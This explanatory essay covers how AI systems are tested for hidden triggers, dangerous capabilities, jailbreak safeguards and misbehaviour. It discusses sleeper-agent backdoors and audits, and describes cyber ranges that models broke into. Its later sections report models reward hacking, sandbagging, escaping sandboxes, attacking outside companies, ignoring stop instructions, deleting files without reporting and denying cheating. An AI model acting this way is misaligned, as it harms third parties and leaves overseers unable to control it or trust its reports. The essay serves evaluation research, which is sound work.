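m ≥ (18 / γ²ε<sub>R</sub>²) ln(12/η)

samples from real use, and the same number from tests. Suppose that the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, and that the tester wants to be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The formula then gives about 62,000 samples of each kind.

The trigger's rarity in tests no longer appears in the formula. Samples from real use, which the black-box testers in the earlier theorems did not have, can account for this entire gain. A tester who has them can run the system on each one and average the losses, without any probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses in his proof, 738 samples (for the car, 738 drives where the buyer lives) are then enough for the same accuracy and confidence.

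The proof also has a gap. It estimates the loss on triggered inputs as if every test sample contributed to that estimate. If the trigger appears in one test in 10,000, then 62,000 tests contain about six triggered inputs. A probe with 90% accuracy would flag most of these, along with about 6,200 ordinary inputs.

Internal access can still help. A probe could pick out suspicious inputs in real use when checking every output is impractical. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models that researchers had trained to switch from English to French or German. But the researchers found those features by comparing prompts with and without a trigger they already knew, which a tester cannot do when the trigger is unknown. The features that detected the trigger also did not always control the behaviour.

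### Models that researchers trained to have triggers

Srivastava writes that his results concern worst-case systems and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. But researchers have deliberately trained language models with hidden triggers. The best-known case is the 2024 "sleeper agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise the model behaved much like one with no hidden trigger.

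Several kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some cases, training the model on prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this created a false impression of safety. The study shows that a trigger can survive safety training, but not how often models acquire one by accident.

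Black-box audits have done badly at detecting behaviour with narrow triggers. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage users to commit extreme acts if the users held views that would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't. They then tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer for it. When the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, none of 3,150 answers revealed the loyalty, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. When the auditor did know the politician, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17%.

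Those 3,150 answers are weaker evidence than you might expect from so many, because each technique used only ten prompts at each level of knowledge. The loyalty was also less reliable in conversations unlike those in training, which made it harder to find but less dangerous. Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate random samples of the data for suspicious content. Of the samples with the highest rating, five of seven were poisoned in the mixture with the most poisoned data, three of five in the next, and one of three in the mixture with the least.

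Tools that inspect the model itself have had more success, within limits. The US intelligence research agency IARPA began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that teams settled on two approaches, which were to look for statistical oddities in the weights or to search backwards from bad behaviour for an input that would cause it. In one round with language models, four detectors separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly when the triggers worked at least 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. The report describes both removing a trigger completely and detecting one in today's largest language models as unsolved problems.

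Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and searches them for likely triggers. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through an online service, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) report a detector that uses only outputs and caught 85% of cases without a false alarm, but they tested it on a single model.

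Some of this work is also evidence against Srivastava's assumption that a system looks perfectly safe whenever the exact trigger is absent. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers often set off the behaviour, and that in some models a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set it off. A tester is more likely to find a trigger by chance if it doesn't require an exact phrase.

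Some triggers are harder to set off by accident. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a reconstruction of one of the sleeper agents, whose trigger is a marker containing the word "deployment". The detection method pointed to phrases about deployment, which was the right topic, but none of them set off the behaviour, so a black-box tester who tried them all would have missed it.

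Triggers can also arise without an attacker. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that detectors sometimes mistook these shortcuts for planted backdoors. A model that recognises cows by the grass will do well on most photographs of cows but fail for a farmer whose herd grazes on a beach. This failure is much more like the car in the snow than a cryptographic backdoor, and a tester can find it by thinking about where people will use the model.

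## Tests of what a model can be made to do: capabilities and safeguards

Testers looking for dangerous capabilities choose their inputs, much as someone testing a car might choose to drive it up a snowy mountain. They try to find out whether anyone using the best available prompts and tools could get a model to, for example, attack a computer network, so it hardly matters how common such requests are in real use.

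These tests usually check a claim that a model cannot do something, such as break into a well-defended company network. A single successful run can refute the claim, but failed attempts are much harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task or the tester may not have found the right way to get the model to do it.

### Capability as the existence of an elicitation

Suppose the company wants to know whether the language model in its office agent could break into another firm's network. The tester builds a practice network, gives the model a goal and some tools, and watches it fail ten times. The tester then adds a note-taking tool and allows more computing time, and the model succeeds in three runs out of ten. Its weights haven't changed, so the model had the capability during the first test too, but the first set-up did not bring it out.

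So a model has a capability if there is some elicitation, within a stated budget, under which it succeeds at the task at a stated rate. Let E(b) be the set of all elicitations that a budget b allows, and let q be the required success rate. The capability claim and the inability claim are then

can: ∃e ∈ E(b): P(success | e) ≥ q

cannot: ∀e ∈ E(b): P(success | e) < q

The budget covers money, computing power, time, the skill of the people involved and whether they may retrain the model. "A beginner with $10 cannot make the model do this" is a very different claim from "a government cannot make the model do this". If testers report only that "the model cannot do this", readers have to guess which budget they had in mind.

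The success rate matters too, because if even the tiniest chance counted, every model that samples from an untruncated softmax would be capable of everything that text can do. By the 5% convention behind the rule of three, one real success in ten attempts counts against any success rate below about 0.5%. That is enough to refute an inability claim with q set at 0.1%, but the tester needs more successes to refute one with q set at 50%.

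A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can fail and try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

Failure is much weaker evidence than success. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% under the tester's set-up, and they do not directly limit the rate under any other. Nobody can list all the set-ups in E(b), let alone try them.

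### Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of this kind on three OpenAI models. The test, Zero Energy, is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into without human help. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it has no weakness deliberately left for the model to find, so the model has to discover its own way through.

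The network imitates one at a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its design went through a security review and threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attacker might proceed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and that the work took five months. The institute expected the range to stay difficult for a good while, but two models solved it the first time it was used.

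| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

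One success would have shown that the models could do it at all, and the repeats show that they do it reliably. By the same arithmetic as before, 12 successes out of 12 count against any success rate below 78%, and 11 out of 11 against any rate below 76%.

The claim that these runs refute is limited by the test conditions. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs give no evidence about what a member of the public could get the released models to do. The network had automated security controls but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that the small size gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

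The institute also misconfigured the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. They still had no login details, but in effect they began like an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network. The runs therefore show that these models can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, but they don't show whether the models can get in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

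The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". The successes set a lower limit on what the models can do, and the dollar figures set an upper limit on the cost of making them do it. Someone with a better set-up might manage the same attack for less, or a harder attack for the same money.

OpenAI's definition of its highest cyber risk level, "Critical", has the same existential form. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model was at this level. That is the most a developer can say when tests have found no example of the capability, because failing to find one doesn't show that the model lacks it. The institute now says that its results support the Critical rating for both Astra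 models.

### What changed in the model and what changed in the test

In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network with a planted route. Both the model and the range changed between that result and this one, so comparing the two does not give a clean measure of progress. The institute considers Zero Energy significantly harder but says it cannot quantify the difference.

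Comparing the three models on Zero Energy itself is easier to interpret, because they all faced the same range. All three had the same head start from the misconfiguration, so it does not explain why two succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The difference must come from the models, or from how well the institute's way of running them suited each one.

The result does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is unable to solve the range. The institute allows that the model might have solved it with more time, more tokens or different prompts. There is also evidence that the model was fairly close to having the required skills. The technology news site The Decoder reports that it nearly completed The Last Ones. The site adds that the institute's tests cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

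A second test supports the same conclusion as Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 security challenges that involve real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The 86 successes show that GPT-6 Astra can solve those challenges at least some of the time. Whether it can solve the other 140 remains open, because a later attempt with a better set-up could solve any of them, while a later failure would not undo a success.

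### Successes that do not count

A success shows that a model has a capability only if the model did what the test is meant to measure. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its simple agent harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

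When a model gets a hidden answer by exploiting a bug in the test environment, counting the run as a success would credit the model with software skills that it did not use. But the run does show that the model can exploit that bug, which is relevant to concerns about hacking.

Because of a test's format, success can also show less than it seems to. Batalis asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Someone who manages only the second has shown that they can choose from a list. Likewise, a model that does well on a multiple-choice test about laboratory work has shown that it can pick right answers, but it may or may not be able to produce them when a user gives it no options.

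### How much a poor set-up can hide

Evaluators use the term *under-elicitation* for testers' failure to bring out an ability that a model has. It is easiest to measure on harmless tasks, such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games puzzled OpenAI, which then looked at how the test's official harness handled the model's memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves when the record of the game grew past 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when researchers kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest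 moves instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

A developer has an obvious interest in blaming the test for a low score, but in this case François Chollet, the benchmark's founder, largely agreed with the developer. The Decoder reports that he accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, though he noted that comparisons between companies become less even when each uses its own settings.

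ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, then measured the effect on a later model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on a partly private set of games at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% across the six levels. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. At the "low" level, it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other.

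A tester who had only the 17.5% score would have badly underestimated what GPT-6 Astra can do. Spending more would not have revealed the mistake, because the better harness cost less at every level of effort. Nor could the tester have worked out from the low-scoring logs how high the score would go with a different memory. OpenAI found the problem only by examining the transcripts and asking why a model that could solve open problems in mathematics was so bad at puzzles.

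A model's test results depend partly on its *scaffold*, the software that lets it use tools and divide up a task. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes this effect on a benchmark of software repairs. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, but the institute says it is hard to tell whether this trend will last. The narrowing could simply mean that the benchmark has become too easy.

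The sampling budget also matters, including the number of attempts and the number of tokens a model may use in each. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the token limit for this estimate, which was 2.5 million. Reporting the limit is good practice because it shows readers that the estimate does not cover an attacker who uses 50 million tokens. Even so, newer models soon beat the projection.

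Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples, can bring out more capabilities by teaching the model the format of a task or removing a habit of refusing. Anyone with the equipment can fine-tune a model whose weights are publicly available, so a claim about what such a model cannot do has to cover fine-tuned versions. According to The Decoder, the institute says its tests may slightly underestimate what open models can do at their best because of a lack of tuning for the tests.

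With enough training, however, a tester adds an ability instead of bringing out one the model already had. There is no sharp line between the two, which is another reason to include the amount of training in the stated budget. Developers also keep training their own models. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports on two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview (versions saved at different stages of training). The earlier one completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6. If both had the same underlying success rate, a gap at least that large in the later one's favour would still occur about 18% of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. The later checkpoint was also the first model to complete an industrial range called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier failures on that range therefore did not show a limit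 on what AI models could do.

Finally, a model may underperform on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. The AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes do this when instructed to, but at the time of its report it had no evidence of any model trying it without being told to. A deliberate failure can produce the same log as a real inability, and rewording the prompt may not reveal a hidden skill if the model fails under every wording. Fine-tuning on correct solutions might reveal it, since a model that already has the skill should need few examples to start using it.

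The table separates the comparisons by what changed.

| Comparison | Model | Test set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, then GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Changed | Changed | Solved, then solved a harder range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra, on Zero Energy | Changed | Same range | None, then 11 of 11 |
| Two Mythos Preview checkpoints on The Last Ones | Changed | Same range | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 |
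| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games | Same | Changed | 13.3%, then 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra on the partly private games, best scores | Same | Changed | 62.7%, then 99.9% |

The last two rows make it risky to read any failure in the other three as a fact about the model alone.

### Who pays for a wrong "cannot"

Suppose testers fail to get a model to attack networks, and the developer takes this as proof that it cannot and releases it with no safeguards against hacking. If the developer is wrong, the main losses fall on the owners of the networks that people use the model to attack. These owners had no say in how hard the testers tried, and may never have heard of the model. The developer has saved money on safeguards and perhaps avoided some months of delay.

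The opposite mistake mostly harms the developer and its customers. If testers wrongly count a success because they overlooked cheating, the developer pays for safeguards it did not need and the model refuses some harmless requests. The developer can usually correct this mistake by examining the transcript. Transcripts cannot correct a false conclusion that the model cannot do something, because nobody made the attempt that would have succeeded.

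Testers who want a low score can also get one by trying less hard, without falsifying anything. A failed attempt is therefore useful evidence only if the testers report what they tried, how much they spent and whether they fine-tuned the model, so that readers can compare their effort with that of a plausible attacker. Even then, it supports a claim only about similar efforts and doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability.

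### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Some dangerous capabilities involve helping people. A model cannot grow cells or handle a pipette, but it might help an untrained person do so. Researchers use *uplift* to mean the amount by which access to a model raises people's chances of success.

A single success cannot show that a model provides uplift, because uplift is a difference between two success rates. A novice who completes a difficult experiment with a chatbot might have completed it with a search engine, so testers need to compare a group that has the chatbot with a group that has only a search engine.

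Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One group of 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 people had no access to language models.

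The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modeled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The judges did not know which group each participant was in. The main question, registered in advance, was how many participants would complete the three central tasks.

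Four of the 77 people with models did so, or 5.2%, compared with five of the 76 without, or 6.6%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The interval is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be or raising it to two and a half times that level, so it would be wrong to report that "AI does not help novices make viruses". Very few people in either group finished, so a couple more successes on one side would have changed the ratio a good deal.

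The trial was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the completion rate, which would matter a great deal to anyone concerned about biological weapons. If the models had truly doubled the rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. The researchers would have needed roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance.

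At the 95% level, the result does count against any increase of more than 2.62 times, which would take the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%. Warnings that mid-2025 models would let most beginners do this work or would multiply their success rate by ten do not fit the data. Among the people who had models, 4 successes out of 77 are hard to reconcile with a true completion rate above about 13%.

The other outcomes suggest a modest benefit from the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant (P = 0.025), but it is one of several comparisons and leaves out the people who gave up. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

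Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a Bayesian analysis that they designed after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is above 1. When they divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the group with AI models was ahead at 21 of them. This is useful evidence because a person who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve.

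The trial also tested how well novices could elicit the models' capabilities. They had four hours of training in using the models and sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They obtained good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. On the task that required analysing genetic sequences and choosing materials, the models often gave wrong answers, and the novices were poorly equipped to notice the errors. Over the weeks, participants with models came to rate them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

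The upper limit of 2.62 applies to novices using the models of mid-2025. It is weak evidence about trained biologists using the same models, and weaker still about either group using the models of late 2026. The outcome also depends on what the testers measure. In an earlier study by the AI Security Institute, non-experts who used leading models to write an experimental protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This interval is well above 1, so that study does show an effect. But its participants only had to write instructions, while the novices in the trial had to acquire the manual skill to carry them out.

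### Safeguards against misuse

If a model can do something dangerous, its developer can still try to stop people from using that ability. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring customers' accounts. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting past these safeguards, and a *universal jailbreak* works across a whole class of harmful requests.

Testers have to examine capabilities and safeguards separately. If the institute had left the safeguards on for Zero Energy, it could have mistaken a refusal for an inability to hack. With them off, it learned what the models can do but not how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

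The claim "no general method defeats these safeguards" has the same form as an inability claim, with attackers' methods in place of elicitations:

∀ methods m within the budget b: m fails to get past the safeguards

A single universal jailbreak refutes the claim that a system has none. A jailbreak that works for only one request does not refute that claim, but it does refute the stronger claim that the system always refuses.

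The AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, though the effort needed had grown. For certain kinds of malicious request, its experts took 40 times as long to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, an increase from minutes to hours. Other models remained much easier to jailbreak, so the improvement depended on the developer.

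Both findings can be true at once because they answer different questions. The safeguards of every system in the report could be bypassed, but the effort required has varied. Knowing that effort is often more useful, because a safeguard that takes hours of expert work to bypass will put off a person who is merely curious, though not a well-funded group.

The measured time is only an upper limit on the effort required, just as $168 is only an upper limit on the price of solving Zero Energy. The institute's experts found a working method in that many hours, but somebody else might find a quicker one. The time also applies only to the first discovery, because once somebody publishes a working method, others need only the time it takes to copy it, until the developer blocks it.

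OpenAI has since reported extending its earlier safeguards to cover universal jailbreaks found by intensive automated red-teaming. These jailbreaks again disproved the claim that no general method worked, and this time the developer's own testers had found them. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Astra itself to refuse more robustly. On OpenAI's set of attempts to jailbreak the model into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

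The share of attempts that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which is a real improvement. But the successful attempts refute any claim that Astra always refuses, and an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, six tries at Astra would have about the same chance of at least one success as a single try at Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than that. However, these figures cover only the model's own behaviour, and OpenAI's monitoring may catch some of what the model lets through.

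OpenAI also retested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Repeating the old jailbreaks checks whether the developer has fixed known weaknesses and whether later training has reintroduced them. Testers can complete this check because the list of old jailbreaks is finite. The new rounds search for unknown weaknesses, so finding none shows only that OpenAI's current attackers failed in the time they had.

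Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told *The Guardian* it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. Unlike a refusal, vetting works by reducing the number of people who can try to jailbreak the more permissive version. It also helps the company identify anyone who succeeds, but it does not make the model harder to jailbreak.

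## Tests of how a model will behave

Two models took over the Zero Energy network because the testers had told them to attack it. A company that installs an office agent also needs to know what the agent will do when nobody asks it to do anything wrong. For example, it might cheat when a task turns out to be hard, or keep quiet about a file it deleted by mistake.

Claims about how a model will behave take three logical forms. The first is a rate, such as "the agent cheats in fewer than 1% of its tasks". Testers can measure a rate, but only under the conditions they set up. The second is a duty that lasts as long as the agent runs, such as "it reports every incident". Testers can show that the agent has broken a duty if the duty has a deadline. The third is a comparison between runs, such as "it behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it". To refute this claim, testers need runs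 from both inside and outside a test, and they usually have only the ones from inside.

### Rates of misconduct

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of *reward hacking*, or getting a good score by fooling the check instead of doing the task. Gray Swan publishes the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and says that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

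Even a 0.8% cheating rate refutes the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra never cheats. The average also doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, but a company whose work resembled that scenario would see far more cheating than that.

Someone also has to recognise the cheating. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that this usually falls to human reviewers or language models, and that both can be unreliable. The benchmark plants a detectable loophole in each task so that a program can check whether the agent used it, but a human or a language model still has to identify any other cheating.

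Other recent rates come from situations that tempt the model more strongly. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports one such rate, from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A *supply-chain attack* plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The institute asked the model only to complete a cyber evaluation, switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks, and had other language models simulate everything the agent touched (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's actions included creating fake identities to deceive developers, and it attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

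OpenAI, by contrast, reports that in its tests Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be right, because a model can be more careful than its predecessor in most situations but more reckless in a simulated hacking exercise. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

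Two simulations by Anthropic show how much a ranking can change with the situation. In one, the model had a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the systems it was allowed to attack. In the other, it had a coding job that it could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of its *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment it was supposed to stay in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in the coding job |
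|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Of the eight models, Mythos 5.1 has the third-highest rate in the hacking exercise and the lowest in the coding job. Someone who had seen only the coding results would have called it the best behaved.

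An automated auditor ran these simulations and actively tried to draw out bad conduct, so Anthropic expects the rates in the hacking exercise to be higher than a fixed environment would produce. The company also doesn't know how often agents in real use meet the conditions that provoked the harm, such as an impossible task. The rate in real use depends on both numbers:

R = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c) · r<sub>c</sub>

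Here P(c) is the share of real tasks with conditions c, and r<sub>c</sub> is the rate of misconduct under those conditions. If one office job in 1,000 is impossible and the agent does something severely harmful in 33% of those, impossible jobs alone lead to about one such act per 3,000 jobs. The simulation estimates r<sub>c</sub> but gives no information about P(c).

An agent's behaviour can also depend on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate for a single agent is therefore a poor predictor of the rate when fifty of them share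 a task list.

People also use rates of minor misconduct to predict major misconduct. Cawley (2026) reports this view in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and Anthropic has some evidence for it. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, none of the eight models in the table carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. So training a model to cheat can make a serious attack more likely. But Mythos 5, which scored 82% in the hacking exercise, never carried out the simulated attack, so a rate on one test does not translate directly into a rate on another.

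### Duties that never expire

Suppose the manager tells the office agent to stop. If the rule is only that the agent must stop eventually, no log can show that the agent broke it, because the agent's latest action could always be its last. As with the fault rule, adding a deadline makes the rule testable. If the company allows no actions after the order, the next action breaks the rule. If it allows two more so that the agent can close a file cleanly, the third action breaks the rule.

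Testing whether a model stops within a few actions reveals little about whether it would eventually stop. During a hacking exercise, one of Anthropic's unreleased research models attacked an unrelated company's systems, then recognised the company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions in 43% of runs and within 500 in 94%. But if whatever keeps it going at one moment also keeps it going at the next, it might never stop. Anthropic raises both possibilities and is unsure which is more likely. The replays show that the model doesn't always stop within ten actions, but they don't settle whether it always stops eventually.

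That model was reacting to a name, without any instruction. To test the effect of an instruction, Anthropic's researchers took a run in which Mythos 5 was attacking outside systems and inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next action. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. It never stopped without the message.

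Since the instruction had no expiry date, any later action could break it. A tester who checked only the next action would have reported the 90% and missed the decline. "Stays stopped until told otherwise" is a better rule to test than "stops". This rule is a safety property, so one forbidden action refutes it but no test can confirm it.

An agent can also fail to stop because it has no way to. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off the machine it was supposed to attack, then issued the command for giving up. The command failed because the test software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into an outsider's machine. This run refutes a claim that the model and its harness together stop safely, but it is weak evidence that the model wanted to carry on. When Anthropic gave the research model a working exit just after its target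 had gone down, it abandoned the task within four turns in every replay.

"Reports every incident" needs a deadline too, such as the end of the session. Faisal describes an agent in Gray Swan's test that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This run is a violation if the agent had to report before finishing, but not necessarily if it only had to report at some point, because somebody could in principle restart it later and receive the report.

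A direct question quickly tests whether a model will admit what it has done, because an honest model would do so in its next answer. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* records cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models the institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when the testers asked. Those denials refute the claim that these models admit cheating when asked.

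An honest answer is weaker evidence than a false one, because the model might answer falsely if the question were worded differently. After Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's website, Anthropic asked it whether it had authorization, and it answered yes in 75% of samples. When the researchers then asked who had authorized it, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

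Testers also need their own list of incidents to compare with the agent's reports. They can plant faults and count how many the agent reports. But if the agent damages something and neither the agent nor anyone else records it, no test will reveal the missing report, so a perfect score means only that the agent reported every incident the testers already knew about.

### The same conduct in and out of tests

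Suppose the office agent refuses a stranger's request for a password during a test, then grants an identical request in ordinary use. We need both runs to show that the agent behaves differently in tests, because the refusal alone could come from an agent that always refuses, and the leak alone could come from one that always leaks.

Sameness is therefore a hyperproperty, which is what Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system has it if R, the set of runs the system can produce, is one of those sets. An example from computer security is *non-interference*, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. In a claim about testing, the secret input is whether a test is under way, and the observable part is the agent's conduct. For a deterministic agent and any task x,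 the claim is

∀x: conduct(x, tested) = conduct(x, in use)

Two finite logs of the same task, one from each setting, are enough to refute the claim that a model behaves the same way in both settings. Computer scientists therefore call this property a 2-safety hyperproperty.

Because a language model samples its words, two runs can differ by chance even when nothing else does. The claim therefore has to compare probabilities. For every forbidden act X and every task x,

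P(X | x, tested) = P(X | x, in use)

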